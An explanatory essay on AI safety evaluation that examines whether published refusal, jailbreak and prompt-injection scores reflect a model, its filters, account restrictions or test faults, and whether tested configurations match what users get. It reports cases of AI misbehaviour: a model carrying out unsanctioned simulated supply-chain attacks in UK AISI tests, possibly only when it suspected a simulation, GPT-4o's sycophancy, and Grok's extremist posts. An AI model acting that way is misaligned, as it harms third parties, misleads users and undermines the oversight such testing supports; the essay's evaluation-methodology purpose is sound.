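The travel agency in the first section mainly faces the last two decisions, so it needs to attack its own booking assistant. It can still use the developer's bare-model results to shortlist models, especially if it plans to run without the developer's safeguards. It can also use them to judge how much it depends on filters that another company controls. If the bare model follows half the injections and the filtered one almost none, the agency needs to know whether the filter stays on when the service is overloaded.

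## Which layer does a published result describe?

A published safety score may reflect a model's refusal training, a filter around the model or a fault in the test. Readers can't tell which from the score alone, so they need to know the test setup and what the service returned when it withheld an answer. Without those details, they can easily mistake a filter's block for a refusal by the model, or attribute answers from a bare API to an app.

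### Two perfect scores

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) tests how well models refuse harmful requests. It covers 335 risk categories, with two prompts per category in each of four languages, or 2,680 prompts in total. One prompt in each pair makes the request directly, and the other adds an appeal to authority. GPT-5.4-mini, a language model, scored each answer 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance.

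GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00. The other 12 models ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Naphade attributes the perfect scores entirely to API moderation, which reportedly blocked every prompt before the model processed it. If so, those two scores measure the companies' filters rather than the models' refusal training. Naphade therefore excludes both models from the range for models judged on their own behaviour.

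A filter would be unlikely to block all of these prompts, because many are about subjects that filters don't usually cover. One group asks for advice in regulated industries, such as law, medicine and finance. Haiku 4.5 scored 0.42 on this group and GPT-4o scored 0.10, so other models often answered. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes real-time monitors that first check whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, and it mentions similar classifiers for GPT-5.5. Such a monitor shouldn't stop a question about tax. OpenAI may run other filters too, but one that blocked all regulated advice would also block many ordinary business requests, and customers would notice.

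The absence of any misses is just as odd. If a filter missed one prompt in 1,000, independently each time, the chance of it blocking all 2,680 would be

0.999²⁶⁸⁰ ≈ 7%

The filters Xin and colleagues tested missed far more than that unless they also blocked many harmless prompts. Here, two companies' filters would both have had to be nearly perfect. Both models also scored 1.00 on the benchmark's older English prompts from 2024.

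At least two other explanations are possible. The companies may have restricted the tester's account, or every request may have failed for a technical reason, such as a setting the newer models don't accept. If the test script recorded errors as refusals, the result would be a perfect score.

In the same study, Naphade got answers from GPT-4o and Haiku 4.5, and used GPT-5.4-mini to write the attack prompts and grade the answers. If all the requests to each company came from one account, a block on the whole account is unlikely. The cause would then have to be specific to the two newer models, and could be stricter filters, restricted access or an incompatible setting. The paper gives no error codes that would settle the question.

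### Harmless prompts as a control

*AIR-BENCH Live* didn't measure how often the moderation blocks harmless requests, a limitation Naphade acknowledges. Including harmless prompts in the same run would have narrowed down which layer the result describes.

Three kinds of control would help. The first is an unrelated question, such as the capital of France. The second is a harmless question on a subject from the test, such as how a fixed-rate mortgage works. The third is a harmless request in the same format as the attack, such as an appeal to authority followed by a request for a soup recipe.

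| Cause of the blocking | Unrelated question | Harmless question on a tested subject | Harmless request in the attack's format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that recognizes harmful requests | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| Filter that reacts to the subject | Answered | Blocked | Answered |
| Filter that reacts to the format | Answered | Answered | Blocked |
| Account block or test error | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

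The last row covers two causes. A tester can tell them apart by running the same script from another approved account. If the unrelated question still fails, the script is probably the cause.

The tester should spread the controls through the whole run, because a provider can restrict an account partway through. OpenAI can move an account into a more restrictive configuration or suspend it after signs of misuse, and a red team's traffic may look exactly like misuse. OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, more cautious refusal boundary, which it switches on for accounts it considers high-risk. So a refusal from Astra might come from the model's own training and still depend on which account sent the request.

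There is some evidence that systems can react to an attack's format. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 264 harmful prompts to eight open models, both unmodified and rewritten with 11 known jailbreaks. They define the

resilience gap = safe-response rate on plain prompts − safe-response rate under attack

On average, the models gave unsafe responses to 11.08% of plainly worded requests and 18.65% of jailbreaks, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. But three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreaks than to the same requests in plain words.

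That may mean these models resist attacks well, failed to understand the rewritten prompts, or refused based on the jailbreak's form without considering the request. Maple and colleagues warn that developers can train a system to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even if the prompt is benign. They recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores, since a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe". The same objection applies to a filter that blocks all 2,680 prompts.

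### Error codes, stop reasons and model names

Harmless prompts show how selective a layer is. A tester who wants to know which layer acted should first check the records that come with each response.

Some error codes show that a request failed for reasons unrelated to safety. On most web services, 401 means the login failed and 429 means the client sent too many requests. Testers should fix the problem and resend the request instead of counting the error as a refusal. Other errors, like the one Microsoft's service returns for a blocked prompt, identify a content filter. A filter can also return what looks like a normal response, so the absence of an error doesn't rule one out.

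On Anthropic's API, for example, the tester needs the category field to tell a classifier block from the model's own refusal. The tester also needs to check the name of the model that answered, since the service may have rerouted the request.

Even "tested through the API" can be too vague. Astra has a misalignment monitor, which reads the model's reasoning and actions and looks for signs that it is exceeding the user's instructions. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), users of ChatGPT or Codex, its coding agent, may be asked to review an action when the monitor pauses a task. In the API, the task stops. The details depend on which of OpenAI's programming interfaces the software uses:

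- The Responses API includes the monitor, but for some requests it can only send an alert, because it can't link them into one conversation.
- The Chat Completions API doesn't include it for Astra, because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there.

The same agent test could therefore end in a pause, a stopped task, an alert or nothing at all.

Timing is a weaker sign. Some of OpenAI's classifiers pause an answer while a second system checks it, but a slow connection looks much the same to the user. OpenAI gave four outside red-teaming companies a testing API that reported blocking decisions at different stages. Ordinary customers don't get this information, so they will often be partly guessing which layer caused a block.

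### Matched runs

The best evidence comes from running the same test twice with only one layer changed. OpenAI did this with Astra's confirmation policy, the instructions for when an agent must get the user's approval, such as before some purchases. It tested agents in realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted outcomes such as leaked data.

| Runs with the outcome (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
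|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome, no policy | 18.8 | 3.4 |
| Any misaligned outcome, with policy | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorized transaction, no policy | 38.0 | 6.8 |
| Unauthorized transaction, with policy | 7.4 | 4.3 |

The policy prevented more than half of the misaligned outcomes for Sol, the older model, but only about an eighth of Astra's. It also makes Astra's advantage look smaller. Sol's overall rate is 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times with it.

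Both ratios are correct. The second describes OpenAI's default for users, and the first is closer to what a developer would get from an agent without a confirmation policy. OpenAI calls the first set-up the "Base Model", which could mislead. Researchers often use that term for a model that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions, but here it means the finished model without the confirmation policy.

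### The 91.5% refusal rate

Two days before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for Sol. The announcement presents this as an improvement in the model layer. The system card describes its jailbreak tests as attacks on the model without production safeguards such as classifiers. So 91.5% is the refusal rate of the bare model. The product's rate should be higher for the same attacks if its additional layers only block requests.

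The comparison with Sol probably exaggerates the improvement. For the card's fixed set of jailbreaks, OpenAI had attacker models write prompts to break earlier GPT models, and it acknowledges that those models can be expected to score lower. Half the prompts came from an attacker not used to produce Astra's training data, which is a sensible check that Astra hadn't just learned one attacker's style. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the 91.5% comes from this set, but any set of attacks chosen because they worked on older models would have the same bias.

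Other published figures for Astra describe different set-ups. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol. The tests that produced the 82.9% and 91.5% figures used different prompts on different subjects, so the gap between them doesn't show that adding filters made Astra refuse less.

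SecureBio also included harmless requests, which AIR-BENCH Live lacked. Astra allowed 95.3% of them and Sol allowed 99%, so Astra's higher refusal rate came with more wrong refusals. But SecureBio counted filter blocks and the model's own refusals together, so its totals don't show which layer stopped a request.

Access level makes an even bigger difference. Daybreak Blue is a more permissive configuration of OpenAI's models for verified cybersecurity defenders. The table shows OpenAI's figures for how often the two models completed security tasks with each kind of access.

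| Tasks completed (%) | Sol, default | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, default | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a proof-of-concept exploit | 5 | 90 | 2.4 | 92 |
| Cyber red-teaming | 8 | 66 | 7.4 | 76.9 |

With default access, Astra looks slightly worse at hacking than Sol, though Astra is the more capable model. OpenAI reported that Astra, with Daybreak Blue access, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. That score is good evidence of what Astra can do, but an ordinary customer couldn't expect to reproduce it. The table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from filters and how much from the model's refusals, because OpenAI reports only the combined effect.

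### Tests with the cyber classifiers off

Government testers often switch off blocking layers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can have developers' cyber classifiers disabled because it is a trusted testing partner, and it does so to measure what a model can do without them. In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI explained that it had disabled the classifiers and given the agents internet access, a combination it said does not reflect how the public accesses these models.

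In September, AISI published a test of Astra, listed on its blog as *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack compromises software that other people depend on, for instance by inserting malicious code into an open-source project. Astra had to solve a difficult cybersecurity challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the tools and the internet, so the attacks affected no real systems.

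According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. OpenAI gives a lower figure of 12% (60 of 499 samples) for AISI's tests of Astra. Neither source explains the difference, which may come from counting different things or using different versions of the test.

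The news headline overstates the main result. In the version with 60 attacks, the instructions did not specify whether internet access was allowed. When AISI stated more explicitly that it was not, the count fell to 2 out of 500. The headline's phrase "despite being told not to" fits only those two samples. The headline also omits that the attacks took place in a simulation.

AISI's result and the 91.5% refusal rate both describe Astra without its production classifiers, but they measure different behavior. OpenAI counted how often the model refused harmful requests from a user. AISI gave the model a legitimate-looking task and counted harmful actions that nobody had requested. The results are compatible because a model could refuse every harmful request and still attack a third party when it gets stuck on a task.

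Readers also can't use 29.2% or 12% to estimate how often Astra does this for customers, because OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block such attacks and AISI designed the situation to provoke them. The simulation may also have affected the result. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and it sometimes identified real inaccuracies in them. If it attacked only when it correctly believed no real target existed, the test would be much weaker evidence about its behaviour outside a simulation.

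A later AISI test measured ability instead of misbehaviour. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed, while Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports AISI's caveats that safeguards were disabled, no security staff were watching the network for intruders, and a router fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

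TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report, gave GPT-6.2 Astra's time on a British cyber test as 5 hours and 18 minutes. That is probably its fastest run, since the median was 15.4 hours. The report also said the model had gone on sale two weeks earlier, which could suggest that any customer can buy this ability. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and the released model has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber assistance.

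The reply is a fair correction about the product, but it doesn't undermine the finding about the model. AISI's result is relevant to anyone worried that someone will steal the weights or jailbreak the filters. AISI would have to run the same test with the safeguards on to learn what someone with an ordinary account could do.

### One model, two products

Claude Fable 5 is in effect Claude Mythos 5 with safety classifiers added, so a failure rate for one product doesn't apply to the other on subjects the classifiers cover.

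The two should behave alike on other subjects. In Anthropic's self-harm conversations on the API, which ran without production classifiers, their failure rates differed by four points, well within the margin of error.

An organisation with access to both products could send them the same prompts, and most of the difference in their responses would come from the classifiers. The comparison works only when Fable 5's own model answers, so Anthropic's fallback option has to be off.

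In an invented example, the classifiers block 600 of 1,000 attack prompts, and Fable 5 gives harmful answers to 8 of the other 400. If the blocked prompts get no answer, the harmful-answer rate is 0.8%. If they go to a fallback model that gives 30 harmful answers, the rate rises to 3.8%. A table might list that 3.8% under "Fable 5", even though the fallback model gave about four-fifths of the harmful answers. Reporting blocks, fallback answers and Fable 5's own answers separately would avoid this confusion.

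Small differences between filter policies can also look like differences between models. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, except that Opus 5 may search source code for vulnerabilities at every access level. If Opus 5 helped with such a search and Fable 5's filter blocked it, a tester might wrongly attribute the difference to weaker refusal training in Opus 5 rather than to the filter rules.

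The word "safeguards" can also mislead. The Opus 5 card states in its introduction that its evaluations "include safeguards" unless otherwise specified, but Anthropic switched off its additional production safeguards for the card's main harmful-request tests. The introduction contrasts the final model with a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards, so "safeguards" seems to include the model's refusal training. Readers need to check the description of each test to learn whether a classifier was running.

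### Comparisons between companies

A table that ranks several companies' models can mix bare models with filtered products without making this obvious. For example, the Opus 5 card includes a prompt-injection comparison by the red-teaming company Gray Swan. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's extra safeguards, but it tested rival models through public endpoints, which may have had filters it couldn't see.

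Any such filters would probably bias the comparison against Claude, since they would stop some attacks that would have worked on the rival models. If Claude still did better, its lead in model robustness would be at least as large as it looked, but if a rival did better, the cause could be its model or its filter. There may have been no bias, because a public endpoint doesn't necessarily filter injections.

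Whether the set-up is unfair depends on what the reader wants to know. If the reader is comparing refusal training, any filters on the rival models would distort the comparison. A developer choosing an endpoint might want those filters left on, and would want Claude tested with whatever protections Anthropic provides to every customer.

OpenAI's own Gray Swan result has a different set-up. OpenAI reports that, on 1,810 attacks from contests in early 2026, attackers would succeed within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. It describes the Astra version as a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" but doesn't say whether Sol had the same safeguards. If Sol didn't, some of the improvement came from the safeguards. Because Astra was tested with safeguards, its 8.5% isn't comparable to a figure for Claude without them.

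Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks, so it failed to refuse 8.5%. This matches the 8.5% figure for hidden instructions that hijack an agent, measured with safeguards on, but the match is a coincidence. The jailbreak figure is about users who ask for forbidden help, and OpenAI presents it as a result for the model layer. The match therefore doesn't mean that the safeguards had no effect.

### API tests reported as findings about chatbots

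Journalists and campaigners have often tested models through an API because it lets them send the same questions many times. The public then hears the results described as findings about a chatbot.

One early case was *Seeking Reliable Election Information? Don't Trust AI* (2024), by the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news site Proof News and the Institute for Advanced Study. Election officials and other experts rated five models' answers to questions that American voters might ask, and judged about half of the answers inaccurate. The researchers disclosed that they had used APIs, but news coverage generally described the answers as coming from chatbots.

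Meta objected that one of the models, Llama 2, was for developers and not what the public would use to ask about elections. It reported that Meta AI, its consumer assistant, mostly directed users to official sources when given the same questions. Repeating the prompts on the product made the comparison useful, but Meta ran the test itself, and directing users to an official source is not the same as answering correctly.

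The API result still mattered for anyone who built a voting assistant on one of these models without adding search or election instructions. It was weak evidence about consumer apps that included these features. Election details change often, so an app that searches current official pages has a clear advantage over a model relying only on its training data.

*Fake Friend* (2025), by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, used both kinds of test. Its researchers first opened ChatGPT accounts as fictional 13-year-olds and asked about subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They then sent the same 60 prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's API and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful.

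The conversations on the teenagers' accounts are evidence about ChatGPT, because the researchers used the app itself. The 53% figure describes the API, although many readers took it as ChatGPT's failure rate. The API requests bypassed the app, so they lacked its system prompt and any information it had about the account. Sending each prompt about 20 times helps measure how much the answers vary, but the study still covers only 60 prompts.

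OpenAI didn't directly address the findings in its public reply, but said it was still working on how ChatGPT recognizes and responds to sensitive situations. The app's rate could have been higher or lower than 53%, and the most direct way to find out would have been to run every prompt in the app several times.

The user's age matters more in newer products. OpenAI trained Astra to apply stricter rules when a user is known or predicted to be under 18, and ChatGPT adds protections such as limits on sensitive content and parental controls. OpenAI tested Astra's behaviour towards teenagers with these protections in place. An API test that never identifies the user as a teenager would mostly measure how the model responds to adults.

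## Is the tested configuration the one users get?

People outside the company usually can't tell whether the tested configuration is the one users get, because a provider can change the weights, the system prompt, the filters or the routing after a test and keep the product's name. Two surveys of AI providers found none whose public documents let an outsider trace a published safety test to the system now answering requests.

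### What can change under one name

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes into three layers. In the model layer, a provider can retrain the weights or store them at lower precision. In the system layer, it can rewrite the system prompt, adjust a classifier, change the search or the tools, or alter the routing rules that decide which model answers. In the surface layer, the chat app and the API can start to behave differently from each other. The paper calls a change "silent" if it materially affects users and the provider doesn't publicly disclose it.

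Most of these changes alter part of the earlier formula for a product, Filter(LLM_s(Filter(P))). New weights change LLM, a new system prompt changes s, and a new threshold changes Filter. Under MLCommons' rule, each of them creates a new system, and the old grade no longer applies. But a reader can apply that rule only if the provider discloses the change.

Some API model names are meant to refer to different versions over time. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" covered ten releases in 19 months. DeepSeek listed them in its release notes, but a success rate published for "deepseek-chat" without a date could describe any of them. To avoid this ambiguity, developers can often request a snapshot, a model version that is supposed to stay fixed.

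### Thirteen providers and four probes

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reviews the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies. None of the 13 documented a full chain of custody, meaning a link from the evaluated model to the served one. A full chain would include a version number for the model the provider tested, an API identifier for the version now running, and a clear account of which changes make the provider repeat its tests or narrow its earlier safety claims.

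The researchers also ran four small probes of deployed systems:

- The first concerned safety redirection, in which a model steers the user away from a dangerous request without refusing it. A script that looks only for refusals could count such an answer as a failure.
- The second compared endpoints that serve DeepSeek V3.
- The third compared languages within a single deployment.
- The fourth repeated queries over 30 days, with settings meant to keep the answers the same.

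The probes showed that behaviour can vary with the type of response, the endpoint, the language and the date. The researchers caution that they can't attribute this variation to a particular mechanism, because no public record ties the deployed system to a specific evaluated model. If answers change between day 3 and day 20, for example, the cause could be new weights, a new filter or a different server. The variation between languages could exist without any change after the test, since a model may always have behaved differently in a language the testers left out.

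### Differences between hosts

Operators can often rent the same model from several companies. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Microsoft's cloud filters OpenAI's models by default in a way that OpenAI's own API does not. Hosts may also run the same weights at different precisions. Together AI publishes the precision it uses for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, another host, does not.

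Sometimes a model's name doesn't even identify its weights. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of long coding sessions, reports that Together AI's "DeepSeek-V3" endpoint served V3-0324, a version from March 2025. Another host could use the same label for a different version, which is one possible reason DeepSeek V3 endpoints differ.

*The name is not the model*, a LessWrong post, compares two access routes that use the same model name and concludes that neither the name nor the version string identified the system that answered. About one in ten refusals on one route, and none on the other, cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that didn't appear in the logged system prompt. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer may have supplied it.

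Safety tests run through a reseller may also measure a different model from the one named in the study. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", services that sell access to well-known models without publicly documenting where they send requests. Here too, a difference between a service's results and the official endpoint's doesn't show which model answered.

### The same snapshot a year later

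Requesting a dated snapshot from its own developer should remove most of these problems. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested this with a fairness audit, which relies on the same assumption as a red-team result. The audit prompted the same dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and September 2026 to decide how much to invest in a start-up. The pitch stayed the same while the founders' names, genders and universities varied. Each run made 5,400 calls, and the prompts were byte-identical across the two runs.

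Taken together, the nine biases that Facchini measured differed significantly between the two dates (p = 0.005). For example, the advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. No single change remained significant after the stricter correction for multiple tests, so the evidence supports a change in the overall pattern. Five weeks later the elite advantage was 0.38, which makes random variation between runs a less likely explanation, although one repeat is weak evidence.

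The 2025 run also did not record which model the API reported, so Facchini relies on the saved code to show which model the run requested. Even if the records are right, no one can tell from the outputs whether OpenAI changed how it served the model or replaced it.

Results can change in less than a year. Claude Fable 5.1's elite advantage rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks under the same identifier, and that change remained statistically significant after the stricter correction.

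Facchini couldn't repeat the test on the other three models from 2025. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the service used for the audit. Google then began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the replacements, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google documented the switch, but an unchanged test script would have started measuring the new model.

### Three items that should match

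Abraham and Bucknall built a scorecard of 29 questions about what providers disclose after release. They applied it to nine developers with their own APIs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also scored seven hosts on a few separate questions. The developers' scores ranged from 8 (Meta) to 23 (OpenAI) out of 37 points.

| What the developer provides | Developers, of nine |
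|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 |
| Identifiers documented as fixed | 5 |
| A list of which snapshot each general name points to | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 (partly) |
| A way to verify that the API serves the tested version | 0 |
| A content policy tied to a model version | 0 |

Developers publish many safety results, but outsiders can't reliably connect them to a running system. Eight of the nine developers have a changelog, but only three or four describe changes in the behaviour of existing models (the paper gives both figures). None of the seven with a chat app discloses which dated snapshot the app runs.

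To link a safety result to the model users get, the identifier that the API returns would have to match the snapshot in the safety report and the content policy that governed that snapshot. For GPT-5, for example, OpenAI's safety report gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while developers can request "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report doesn't specify which dated snapshot produced its results, and OpenAI's usage policies cover the whole service rather than individual snapshots.

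Anthropic comes closest to giving users the tested configuration. Its documentation says that, starting with the Claude 4.6 generation, each model identifier always refers to the same snapshot, and its Opus 4.7 report says that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. A developer can therefore request the evaluated model by name.

But the model name in the API's response is only Anthropic's assertion, and outsiders cannot verify that the weights, system prompt and classifiers match those in the evaluation. For some dangerous capabilities, the report also gives the highest score from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. In Park and colleagues' notation, pinning a snapshot fixes the model m, but a red team also needs to know the state s and the filters.

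Better identification is technically possible. Replicate, a hosting service, labels each version with a content hash, a code computed from the version's files, so changing a file would change the code. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version they requested.

One person assigned all the scores in *Silent Updates*, and a co-author checked the evidence without rescoring the providers. The scorecard measures public disclosure, so a low score isn't evidence that a company secretly swaps models. Outsiders who want to check for themselves may face legal obstacles, because six of the nine developers have terms that prohibit benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way.

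The two surveys use the same vocabulary and reach the same conclusion, but it is unclear whether they share authors or data. Their samples differ (seven developers and six hosts in one, nine developers and seven hosts in the other), and *Silent Updates* doesn't cite the ICML paper. Both probably cover many of the same large companies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the samples were separate.

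### Grok's instructions in July 2025

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt, not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company traced the problem to a software update on the night of 7 July. The update unexpectedly added old instructions about how to interpret users' posts and stayed live for 16 hours. Dataconomy reported that the instructions told Grok to "tell it like it is" and to "reflect the tone and context of the post".

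On this account, the update changed the system prompt but not the weights, so testing the weights alone couldn't have caught the change. Testing the complete bot's replies to extremist posts probably would have caught it.

The weights still mattered, because the model wrote the posts. A model with stronger refusal training might have ignored an instruction to match an extremist's tone. Red-teamers could have tested for this weakness by giving the model bad instructions, though they couldn't have known that xAI would later supply such instructions by accident.

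### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this behaviour mainly to training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It hadn't proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

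OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. Within a few days, users of "GPT-4o" therefore got the new weights with the original prompt, the new weights with a corrected prompt, and the old weights.

The original system prompt may have been part of the problem. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin, who wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI's longer account mentions the system prompt only as part of the fix. The model and the prompt probably both contributed, but neither source indicates how much each mattered.

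Since the weights had changed, testing them could have caught at least some of the problem. OpenAI tested the new model before launch, and its automated evaluations and a trial with a small group of users looked good. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched anyway. None of its launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. A red team that measured only jailbreaks could have missed the failure even if it had tested the same version that users got.

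### Should providers announce every change?

Providers have good reasons to change a product quickly and without much explanation. They may be able to block a newly discovered jailbreak within hours, while waiting for a full re-evaluation would leave it working for longer. A detailed announcement could also help attackers get around the fix. Developers who release their weights can't rely on quick fixes. *Security Stress Test*, a report on DeepSeek-V4-Pro by the research group FAR.AI, warns that attackers can reuse one fixed piece of text across many harmful requests, and that nobody can patch the copies already released.

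Han, Jung and Lee also warn, in *SURE*, that an update can raise the overall safety score while bringing back failures that an earlier version had suppressed. In a hypothetical example, a patch fixes the responses to 30 of 1,000 test prompts and breaks the responses to 10 others. The score improves by two percentage points, but the product is now worse for operators whose users send requests like those 10. Han and colleagues propose comparing the old and new versions on a fixed set of prompts before release.

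Unrecorded changes make it hard to tell whether a fix worked. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) gives the example of regulatory proceedings over Grok in late 2025. Nobody could definitively distinguish the version that had produced harmful outputs from the one deployed to fix them, which effectively broke the audit trail.

The case for speed doesn't justify keeping the change secret. A provider could block the jailbreak immediately and later publish the date, the changed component and a new version number, without describing the attack. Abraham and Bucknall propose a similar rule for changes to system prompts, classifiers, routing and similar components. Measurable drift in a model's answers would require updated documentation, and a large change in capabilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation. They don't specify the thresholds, and they acknowledge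 that providers might optimize for the prompts used to measure drift.

A change log would make results only partly comparable again. A tester could see that two results came from different versions of the product, but not how much the versions differ. To measure that, someone would have to run the same attacks on both. A provider has good reason to withdraw a version with a known jailbreak from public use, but it could keep that version available to approved auditors.

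Testers can also check for changes themselves. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a position paper, proposes that researchers who rely on hosted models publish a small set of repeatable checks with their results, such as whether the model still refuses certain requests. Running these before and after the main test would reveal large changes but could miss small ones. If an update alters the answers to 2% of prompts, a random set of 50 would miss it with probability

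0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

With 200 prompts, the chance of missing it falls to about 2%.
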